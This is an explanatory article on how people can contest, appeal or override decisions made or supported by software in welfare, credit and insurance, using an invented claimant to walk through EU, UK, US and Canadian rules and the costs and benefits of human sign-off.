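# Contesting and overriding AI allocation decisions: whether procedural safeguards are enough or institutions must change

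## AI allocation decisions, and what it means to contest or override one

An allocation decision gives, withholds or ranks access to something scarce or valuable, such as a welfare benefit, a medical treatment, a loan, a job or a share of a public budget. Officials and managers have always made such decisions, usually by applying written rules to the facts of a case and using their own judgment where the rules don't settle it. Many now use software that predicts something about the applicant, such as whether a borrower will repay or how much care a disabled person needs, and turns that prediction into a decision or recommendation. Much of this software relies on machine learning, which bases predictions on patterns in past cases rather than on rules written by a person.

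Agencies and companies adopt these systems because they expect faster, cheaper and more consistent decisions, and sometimes more accurate ones. The systems also make mistakes, and the people affected may not know that software was involved. Legislators and researchers have therefore proposed extra steps to keep people in charge, such as requiring a human signature on important decisions. They disagree about whether these steps are enough or whether the institutions that use the software must also change.

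### One claim, from application to outcome

Joan, an invented claimant, has severe arthritis and applies to a public agency for a weekly care payment. The law grants the payment to anyone who needs help with daily living on most days. The agency cannot observe that need directly, so its software estimates the probability that a claimant qualifies, and the agency pays when the estimate is above 0.60. Joan scores 0.52. The agency's records still list an adult son at her address, although he moved out in the spring. With the correct record, she would have scored 0.71.

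| Stage | What happens | Where a person could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Before any claim | The agency buys the software and sets the cut-off at 0.60. | Agency leaders, legislators or the public can object to the purchase or block it. |
| Application | Joan fills in a form, and the software adds her medical and household records. | Joan or an adviser can correct the records, if the agency lets her see them. |
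| Sorting | One model ranks new claims by risk of error and puts Joan's in a slow queue for extra checks. | A supervisor can move the claim to another queue. |
| Scoring | A second model produces the 0.52 and a proposed refusal. | A manager can arrange for scores near the cut-off to go to a senior colleague. |
| Review | A caseworker opens the file and sees the proposal. | The caseworker can approve the refusal or replace it with an award. |
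| Waiting period | The refusal sits for ten days before it takes effect. | Joan, the caseworker or a second official can raise a doubt. |
| Notice and challenge | The agency sends Joan a letter with its reasons. | Joan can ask the agency to reconsider, and then go to an independent tribunal. |
| Final outcome | The tribunal spots the outdated record and awards the payment. | Managers can search for the same error in other claims, and repair or withdraw the software. |

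Errors can enter at different points along this path. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop on government AI, lists the main kinds. Before Joan even applies, developers may have trained the software on inaccurate or biased data, or translated the law into code badly. The data about her may be wrong, as they are here. A caseworker may misread an unclear recommendation. And a tool that works with probabilities will get some cases wrong even when everybody does their job perfectly. A caseworker reading Joan's file could easily notice that the son has gone, but would be unlikely to notice that the training data included too few people with arthritis.

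Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use two standards to judge whether a decision is wrong. The first is whether it matches the facts. If Joan does need help on most days, the refusal is wrong. The second is whether it matches what her true circumstances warrant. If p(x) is the real probability that a person with features x meets the test, and τ is the agency's chosen cut-off, then the agency should pay whenever p(x) > τ. In practice it has only the model's estimate, p̂, and the features on file, x̃, so it pays whenever p̂(x̃) > τ. A poor estimate or a bad record can therefore make the decision wrong by the second standard.

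Suppose Joan's real probability is 0.71 and she does need help on most days. Refusing her is then wrong both under the agency's rule and in fact. Now suppose a neighbour's real probability is 0.52, but she also needs the help. Refusing her is wrong in fact, even though the agency applied its rule correctly. The agency accepted some refusals of this sort when it set the cut-off at 0.60, so the cut-off is as much an ethical choice as a technical one.

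### Automated decisions, recommendations and rankings

In a fully automated decision, the software's output takes effect without anyone looking at the case. Joan's refusal would have been fully automated if the agency had skipped the caseworker's review. Some public bodies let software alone approve an application but require a person to decide any refusal. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024), a study of European migration systems, describes the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who need no visa. The software issues an authorisation when its checks turn up no match, and officials in a national unit decide all the other cases. Norway's immigration directorate treats family immigration and citizenship applications in much the same way.

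When an AI system makes a recommendation, a human still makes the final decision, as when the caseworker finds a proposed refusal in Joan's file. This is formally quite different from full automation, but the practical difference depends on what the caseworker does next. A caseworker who approves every proposal within seconds has effectively left the decision to the software. "Delegation" means leaving a decision to an AI system, either formally or by approving whatever it proposes. The informal kind can arise without anyone intending it, through automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

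A ranking can determine which cases officials open first and how closely they examine them. Agencies often present this as a purely administrative step. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and its officers scrutinised applicants rated as higher risk more closely. When two civil society organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It withdrew the tool before a court could hear the case. Palmiotto notes that applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were refused more often. Another Home Office system flagged couples for possible sham marriages, and a flag could lead to interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days to the wedding.

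*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) describes a Dutch court's ruling on SyRI, a government system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud. The court held that submitting a risk report on someone affects that person significantly, even though the report has no legal effect. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article on decisions with several stages, notes that an early automated step can rule out some results before the person who formally decides has seen the file. If the care fund ran out of money every November, for example, the model would have settled the allocation in September by putting Joan's claim in the slow queue, whatever the caseworker thought of her claim in December.

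### Contesting, recourse, appeal, override and sign-off

To contest a decision is to argue that it is wrong and ask someone to change it, as Joan does when she tells the agency that her son has left. In recourse, a person instead accepts that the decision was correct and changes her own circumstances to get a different result. If Joan's son had still been living there, recourse would have meant that he moved out and she filed a new claim. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the more ordinary example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have earned her an interview. They argue that recourse concerns a future decision and assumes a cooperative setting in which the applicant trusts the model, while contesting concerns a past decision and is adversarial from the start, because the institution may prefer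 that nobody finds the error.

Huang and Grote also distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision. A household bill in Joan's name alone might get her file reopened, but a tribunal could reasonably want more before awarding her the payment.

Contestability is the degree to which affected people can in practice get a wrong decision changed. Landau and colleagues define it similarly, as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision", while Huang and Grote use the word more narrowly, for providing information on which a person can base a challenge. The practical sense is more useful for judging a safeguard, because a right to object can exist on paper and be nearly impossible to use. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a short companion to the workshop report, mentions a participant with severe physical disabilities who depends on intensive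 daily assistance. She described how hard it was to challenge the Idaho agency that runs Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, after the agency introduced an automated assessment of need.

People also disagree about what a challenge may cover. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses written submissions on the subject, and some submitters wanted the grounds for a challenge to include the algorithm's design, its training data and its effects on whole groups. On that view, Joan could object to the 0.60 cut-off itself, or join a class action with other claimants whose household records are outdated.

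An appeal is a formal challenge brought before a body with the power to overturn the decision. Joan contests the refusal when she phones the caseworker, but she appeals only when she takes her case to the tribunal.

An override happens when a human with authority replaces the system's output with another decision, even if no one has challenged that output. If the caseworker had read the medical notes, doubted the 0.52 and awarded the payment, she would have overridden the software, and Joan might never have known she was nearly refused. Human sign-off is a rule that a decision has no effect until a named person approves it. It gives the caseworker a chance to override the software but cannot ensure that she uses that chance well. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, groups such arrangements under "human oversight", meaning human judgment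 at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. He distinguishes this from the ways a public or its representatives might govern the algorithm as a whole.

### Three tools, and the line between procedure and redesign

Impact-weighted sign-off reserves human approval for decisions where an error would do more harm, or makes the approval requirements stricter for those decisions. An agency might require a caseworker to sign every refusal of care but let small corrections to payment dates go through without a signature.

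A deliberation window is a minimum time that must pass before someone approves a decision or before it takes effect. Joan's ten days are an example, and they help her only if somebody uses them to look at the file again.

A contestability register is a public list of challenges to automated decisions, their outcomes and what the institution changed as a result. An entry for Joan's case would include the outdated record, the tribunal's award and any correction to other claimants' files.

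Writers do not always use the terms for these tools in the same way. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, writes of contestability registers and "impact-weighted" measures, but his weighting concerns how much attention and money a government reserves for serious problems, not who signs off on an individual decision.

As described, all three tools are procedural safeguards. A procedural safeguard adds a step to a decision process but leaves unchanged who decides, who pays and what the institution rewards. Institutional redesign changes at least one of these, or who can stop the system. A law that made Joan's agency pay compensation for each wrongful refusal from its own operating budget would be redesign, because it would move the cost of the error from Joan to the agency. Giving an outside inspector the power to switch off the software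 would also be redesign.

Some measures fall between procedure and redesign, depending on their details. If managers may waive the ten-day deliberation window whenever a backlog builds up, the window is procedure, because the same people remain in control under the same pressure to clear cases. If a statute fixes the ten days and pays for the reviewers from a separate budget that the agency cannot spend on anything else, managers can no longer hurry a refusal through, and waiting no longer reduces their funds. That is closer to redesign, although the agency still pays nothing when it refuses someone wrongly. Sahoo's proposals are also closer to redesign. He wants mandatory human deliberation on high-impact choices and constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that work on long-term problems. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives a reason why the legal footing matters. Firms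 that would like to keep people involved may be unable to afford it while their competitors automate, so law becomes a key means of making that commitment last.

### Three positions

One view is that good procedure is enough. Landau and colleagues hold that advanced systems can be deliberately designed to allow effective challenge, perhaps more so than the systems now in use. They say this depends on agencies giving people understandable notice, testing the challenge process before launch and keeping records that allow them to reproduce a decision. They add that agencies should not use techniques incompatible with effective challenge. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes the aim as "a credible second look", meaning an impartial reconsideration on a fixed timetable, with an explanation and a remedy that make sense to the person concerned.

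Green believes that human review mostly fails, and that rules requiring it make bad systems seem legitimate. He would require an agency to justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the justification. His proposal is partly procedural, because it requires a written justification, and partly institutional redesign, because it lets people outside the agency reject that justification.

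The most pessimistic position is that competition will make any procedure an empty formality. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps. It predicts that companies that keep strict human oversight will fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI. Sahoo extends the argument to government, claiming that institutions come to treat human deliberation as an expensive delay and cut it back until too few people have the skill or standing to contest anything. He concludes that registers and similar measures postpone this outcome but don't prevent it, and that only redesign could do more.

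## What the law already requires

No single statute governs allocation decisions that rely on software. A claimant, borrower or job applicant may have to look in data protection law, AI law, employment law or insurance law. What she can demand depends on where she lives and how large a part a human played in the decision. These are the main rules in the EU, the UK and the United States as of December 2026:

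| Rule | Who must comply | What triggers it | What the person can demand | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Public bodies and companies that handle personal data | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | No such decision unless an exception applies; under an exception, human intervention and a chance to contest | May 2018 |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 86 | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Use of a high-risk system; for Article 86, a significant adverse decision that rests on its output | Notice, and an explanation of the system's role | Main duties from 2 December 2027 |
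| EU: Platform Work Directive | Digital labour platforms | An automated system makes or supports the decision | An explanation, and a human review with a written answer | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR | Public bodies and companies that handle personal data | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | 5 February 2026 |
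| California: automated decision rules | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Technology replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision | Notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Companies that use decision software in covered fields | The software materially influences a consequential decision | Notice, an explanation, correction of data and human review | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
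| California: SB 1120 | Health plans and health insurers | A decision about medical necessity | A decision by a licensed clinician | 1 January 2025 |
| Arizona: HB 2175 | Health insurers | A refusal on grounds of medical necessity | Individual review by a medical director | 1 July 2026 |

### The European right and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects for her or affect her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

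An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person still has the right to human intervention, to give her point of view and to contest the result. The rules are tighter for sensitive information. Joan's care claim depends on her medical records, so her agency could automate the refusal only with her explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

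All of this depends on the word "solely", which has long worried lawyers, as the barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. If Joan's agency dropped the caseworker's review and let the software send out refusals, Article 22 would apply. If the agency kept the caseworker but expected her to approve two hundred files a day, it could argue that a person made each decision and that Article 22 did not apply. If that argument succeeded, Joan would have fewer rights against the same refusal.

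She also loses some ways of finding out what happened. The GDPR guarantees an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision only if Article 22 covers that decision. A claimant who suspects that the reviewer merely signs what the software proposes may therefore be unable to get the information that would prove it. She keeps her general rights to see the data an organisation holds about her and to have mistakes corrected. Those rights might be enough for Joan, whose household record is outdated, but they would do little for a claimant whose data are accurate and whose score is wrong.

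In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities took the view that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 with a token human review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, finding that human involvement in deactivating several drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. However, the drivers had to go to court to establish this, and few people who lose a benefit or a loan will do the same.

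### How SCHUFA narrows the gap

The most important ruling on the scope of Article 22 is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Case C-634/21* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

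That answer would have left her with nobody to question, because SCHUFA said it had decided nothing and the lender, which had made the decision, generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, organisations could get round Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

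The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it. A regulator can therefore act against an unlawful system without waiting for a complaint. If a national law authorises automated decisions, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the result.

After SCHUFA, a court can ask whether an earlier step effectively determined the outcome, even if a human signed off at the end of the process. The ranking that put Joan's claim in a slow queue could be challenged on the same ground if the delay affected her seriously enough.

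The Court did not say how closely a lender must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. The legal analysis site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of the facts. Suppose that 1,000 applicants score below a bank's usual minimum. If staff refuse 990 of them, the case looks much like SCHUFA. If staff refuse 700 and lend to the other 300 after reading their bank statements, the score still matters a great deal, but people seem to be making at least some of the decisions. The line lies somewhere between these two cases, and the refusal rate alone isn't enough to place it, since careful reviewers would also agree with a very accurate score most of the time. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal in that case, and whether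 one of the exceptions made the scoring lawful.

It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. The Court was worried about a score that passes from one company to another, whereas Joan's agency runs its own software and employs the caseworker who reads the result. Her lawyer could argue that the 0.52 was already a decision because caseworkers almost always follow the software. The agency could reply that the Court was addressing a different problem. Joan's lawyer probably has the better argument, since the Court defined a decision by its effect on the person, not by who employs the scorer. Joan would still need figures on how often caseworkers depart from the software's proposals, and the agency holds those figures.

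### What an explanation must contain

Once Article 22 applies, the person can ask how the organisation reached its result. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling, sets out what the answer must include. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved. The information it did supply also appeared to be wrong, since it suggested that her credit was very good.

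The Court of Justice held that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm does not meet this standard, because few people could understand it. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result may help. To show Joan which record to dispute, her agency might write that its records showed another adult in her home, and that without this entry her score would have been 0.71, above the cut-off of 0.60.

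An organisation can no longer refuse such a request simply by claiming a trade secret. If it believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. But the ruling concerns decisions under Article 22, so an organisation that shows real human involvement can still avoid this duty.

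### A possible change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would weaken the article from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a rule permitting automated decisions whenever certain conditions are met. The conditions would look much the same, but it would be harder to argue, as the Court did in SCHUFA, that the law starts from a prohibition.

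Member states at first seemed ready to drop the idea, as EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus*, but it returned in a milder form in the Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The draft restores a person's right not to face a solely automated decision. It also makes the contract exception easier to use. At present, a customer can argue that automation isn't "necessary" for a contract if an employee could make the same decision. Under the draft, the fact that a human could make the decision would not stop a company from automating it.

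The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has a position too, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. Until the two agree, the existing Article 22 remains in force, along with the Court's interpretation of it.

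### What counts as a real reviewer

The UK has already loosened its rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use health data or other sensitive information, so they would still protect Joan.

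The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls the new system "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy. This right is most useful to people who know they have it and have the energy to use it. The ICO can still act against an organisation that offers no safeguards, but it can no longer presume that the automated decision itself was unlawful.

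The new law at least defines "solely". A decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the organisation relied on profiling, meaning software that evaluates or predicts something about a person. *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that a decision falls outside the rules if a human reviews the case, has discretion to change the result and doesn't simply rubber-stamp it. Chambers, a legal publisher, tells employers that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to alter it. A caseworker who first sees Joan's file after the refusal letter has gone out would therefore not count.

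The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is due to give more detail. The regulator published this guidance as a draft on 31 March, and the consultation closed on 29 May. It was still a draft in June, although the law firm Hogan Lovells expected a final version in the summer, so organisations should check its status before relying on it. The draft takes a broad view of what a "decision" is, according to the law firm Wiggin. This matters because British courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) also reported evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

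California's privacy regulator has written a more exact test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Joan's caseworker might meet the first and last conditions and still fail the test because she never opens the medical notes.

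The Californian rules apply to decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, and businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. A business must give notice before it uses the technology and explain on request how it reached a result. It must also generally let people opt out, but can refuse if it offers an appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision. The rules do not bind public agencies, so a benefit claimant in Joan's position would have to rely on other law, including the constitutional right to a hearing.

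Definitions like these make it harder to defend having a reviewer in name only. A company that wants to stay outside the rules has a reason to train its reviewers and give them real authority. But the tests cover what reviewers know, read and are allowed to do, so a reviewer can meet all of them and still miss most of the software's mistakes.

### Laws that apply even when a human decides

Legislators can avoid the argument over nominal reviewers by giving people rights whenever software plays a substantial part in a decision. Colorado's new statute, SB 26-189, takes this approach. It applies when software "materially influences" a consequential decision, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The statute would probably still cover a lender whose staff read the software's score and then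 sign the refusal.

Colorado law places its strongest duties on companies after an adverse outcome. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes this as a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service, or gives them materially worse terms. The company then has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in plain language, according to *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, by the security firm Bright Defense. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, also lists rights to correct data and to obtain meaningful human review.

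Governor Jared Polis signed the statute on 14 May 2026, less than two weeks after its introduction. It repealed a broader 2024 law that had never taken effect. Skadden links the change to federal pressure, including a task force set up to challenge state AI laws. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

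The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, even if they are self-employed. It covers decisions that an automated system makes or supports. A worker can ask for an explanation and then for a review, and the platform must give a reasoned written reply within two weeks. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must also give its human overseers the authority to override the system, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. This last protection is closer to institutional change, because it changes what a reviewer risks by disagreeing with the system. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and a worker's protection depends on whether her country has done so.

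The EU's AI Act places duties on organisations that build or use "high-risk" systems, including software that assesses people for public benefits, credit or jobs. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a human overseer can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to inform the people affected by the decisions. Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a system's output can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final decision. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making also covers software that only assists federal officials.

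None of these three articles would entitle Joan to a fresh decision by a human. They would require her agency to have a capable overseer and to explain its decision, but she would need other law to get the refusal changed. She would also have to wait, because the Council adopted a postponement on 29 June 2026, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems such as her agency's now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI that serves as a safety component in products start on 2 August 2028, according to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties, but it applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use it before those dates.

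### Decisions that only a clinician may make

Some US states go further and reserve certain health insurance decisions for medical professionals. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that judgment, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers may still use AI to help process requests, but the tool must take account of the individual patient, not only group data.

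Under Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review a refusal on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include software. Approvals can go through without individual review, as they can under the EU's ETIAS scheme.

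Both laws have limited reach. Many large American employers pay for their workers' care directly instead of buying insurance, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules. The two laws also do not govern federal programmes such as Medicare's WISeR, which uses AI to help review requests for treatment.

Both statutes already require human involvement, so an insurer cannot avoid the rule by arguing that a human was involved. Any dispute is about whether the doctor exercised independent judgment. Neither statute sets a minimum review time or limits how many cases one doctor may handle, so a patient who suspects that the doctor simply signed what the software proposed has to prove it from records the insurer holds.

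## Deciding which decisions a human must sign off

Statutes in California and Arizona specify which insurance decisions need a clinician. Most organisations that use decision software have no such list and must decide for themselves which decisions need human sign-off. If an agency makes 200,000 decisions a year, from correcting a payment date to refusing home care, and requires a signature on all of them, its reviewers will have only seconds for each. Impact-weighted sign-off reserves their time for the decisions where a mistake would do most harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advises more formal and robust oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter approaches elsewhere (EDPS, 2026). An agency must still decide how to measure impact and how much of it should trigger a signature.

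### How Canada scores a system

Since 2019, Canada's federal government has had rules on which automated decisions a human must sign off. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that federal departments use to make or support decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before launching a system, a department answers a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must provide.

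The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, uses 65 questions to assign up to 169 risk points: 55 for the data, 52 for the impact of the decisions, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Another 41 questions, on measures such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection, carry up to 77 mitigation points. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points takes 15% off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the impact level.

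| Level | Score | Likely effects of a decision | Who may make the final decision | Expert review before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The software | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The software | At least one expert |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | Only a human | At least one expert |
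| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | Only a human | At least two experts |

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the 2023 version's requirement that a human make the decision at Levels III and IV. The draft also specified that people should take part in quality assurance and be able to override the software at Levels I and II, and should review its output for accuracy and appropriateness before making the decision at Levels III and IV.

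Suppose Joan's agency were Canadian and its software scored 95 risk points. That is 56% of the maximum, which would put the system at Level III, where a caseworker would have to decide her claim. If the agency also earned 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the score would drop to about 81, or 48%. That would put the system at Level II, where the software could refuse Joan's claim on its own. Good audit trails and wide consultation may well make a wrong refusal less likely, but they don't reduce what Joan loses if one happens.

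The weights also mean that a system with the maximum score on every impact question and no points elsewhere would reach only 31%, which is Level II. Real systems always score some points for their data and design, but this one would need about 35 more points to reach Level III. The total therefore measures how risky a project is overall, which is only loosely related to how badly a single error would hurt someone.

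The directive also assigns each system a single level, even if the system makes different kinds of decisions. The decision to refuse Joan care would be treated the same as the decision to award it to her neighbour, although a wrong refusal could leave someone without care and a wrong award would cost the agency some money.

### When a review is worth its cost

An agency can draw a finer line by asking what a review of each type of decision is likely to prevent. Let p be the probability that the software's output is wrong, h the harm a wrong decision does, c the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct) and r the cost of one review. Sign-off is worth requiring when

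p × h × c > r

The first two terms give the expected harm of leaving the decision to the software. Multiplying by the catch rate gives the part of that harm a reviewer would prevent. In a hypothetical example, there are two types of decision, and each review costs $25. Type A might be a refusal of home care, and type B a small adjustment to a monthly payment.

| | Type A | Type B | Type A, weak review |
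|---|---|---|---|
| Error probability | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Harm per error | $20,000 | $200 | $20,000 |
| Expected harm per decision | $400 | $20 | $400 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Value of a review | $200 | $10 | $20 |
| Worth $25? | Yes | No | No |

Only type A decisions justify a human signature, even though the software makes five times as many mistakes on type B. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $20 of harm per type B case, which is too little to justify review. Reviewing type A decisions is worth its cost if reviewers correct more than 6.25% of the errors. That sounds easy, but an agency has to measure how many errors its reviewers correct rather than assume they meet the threshold.

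If the catch rate for type A does fall to 5%, the current review prevents only $20 of the $400 of expected harm per decision. The agency still can't safely drop the review and keep using the software as before, because most of that harm remains. A slower review that cost $100 and brought the catch rate back to 50% would prevent $200 of harm per decision, making it much better value than the cheap review. If no affordable review works, the agency can improve the software or stop using it for these decisions.

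The formula leaves out the harm reviewers do when they change a correct output to a wrong one. Suppose reviewers of type A decisions catch half the errors but also wrongly change 1% of the correct outputs, and each new error does the same $20,000 of harm. The new errors cost 0.98 × 0.01 × $20,000, or $196 per decision, which cancels nearly all of the $200 benefit. The software is right 98% of the time, so even a small rate of mistaken overrides affects many cases. Mistaken overrides may do less harm than this if they mostly give money to people who don't qualify, but an agency should still count them.

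The chance of error also varies within a type. Joan's estimated chance of qualifying was 0.52, just below the cut-off of 0.60, so refusing her was much more likely to be a mistake than refusing a claimant at 0.05. Sending cases near the cut-off to a senior caseworker is a sensible use of her time if she can find information the model didn't have. But this won't catch every bad record. If the outdated entry for Joan's son had lowered her score to 0.10, her refusal would have looked safe and nobody would have opened the file. The agency therefore also needs to review a random sample of apparently clear cases to find out how often those decisions are wrong.

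The harm figure is the hardest to defend. It has to include what the claimant loses, such as the consequences of a fall when no carer is there, and people will disagree about how to value that. An agency that counted only its own losses could easily set the figure near zero and conclude that no refusal needs a signature. The agency should therefore publish the figure and let claimants' representatives challenge it.

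Some decisions may belong with a human even if software would rarely get them wrong. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws lessons from American administrative law, under which Congress must give agencies guiding principles when it delegates power to them and must be especially explicit about questions of major significance. He is writing about using AI to govern AI, and suggests that people might keep firm control over matters such as critical risk thresholds because human lives depend on them. A benefits agency could apply the same reasoning to the withdrawal of life-sustaining care and require a human to make that decision from the start.

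### Small errors in large numbers

A sign-off threshold applied to each decision separately can miss most of the harm a system does. Suppose the agency makes 1,000 type A decisions and 100,000 type B decisions a year. Without review, the type A errors do $400,000 of harm (1,000 × 2% × $20,000). The type B errors do $2 million (100,000 × 10% × $200), five times as much, but no type B decision meets the threshold.

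The test is still right to reject individual review of type B decisions, which would cost $2.5 million and prevent only $1 million of harm. But the agency could check a random sample of 1,000 for $25,000. The sample would contain about 100 errors, and reviewers who catch half of them would find about 50. If half of those 50 came from one outdated address database, repairing it could prevent roughly $1 million of harm a year. When an agency makes many small decisions, the most important reviewer is the one who can identify patterns in the errors and order repairs.

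The number of decisions a system makes has little effect on its score in Canada. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments state the proportion of their clients the system will cover, but no risk question covers the number of decisions. A system that decides all 500 applications for a small grant would fall in the highest band for coverage, while one that handles a fifth of five million benefit claims would fall in the lowest. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat does suggest reassessing a system more often when it handles large volumes.

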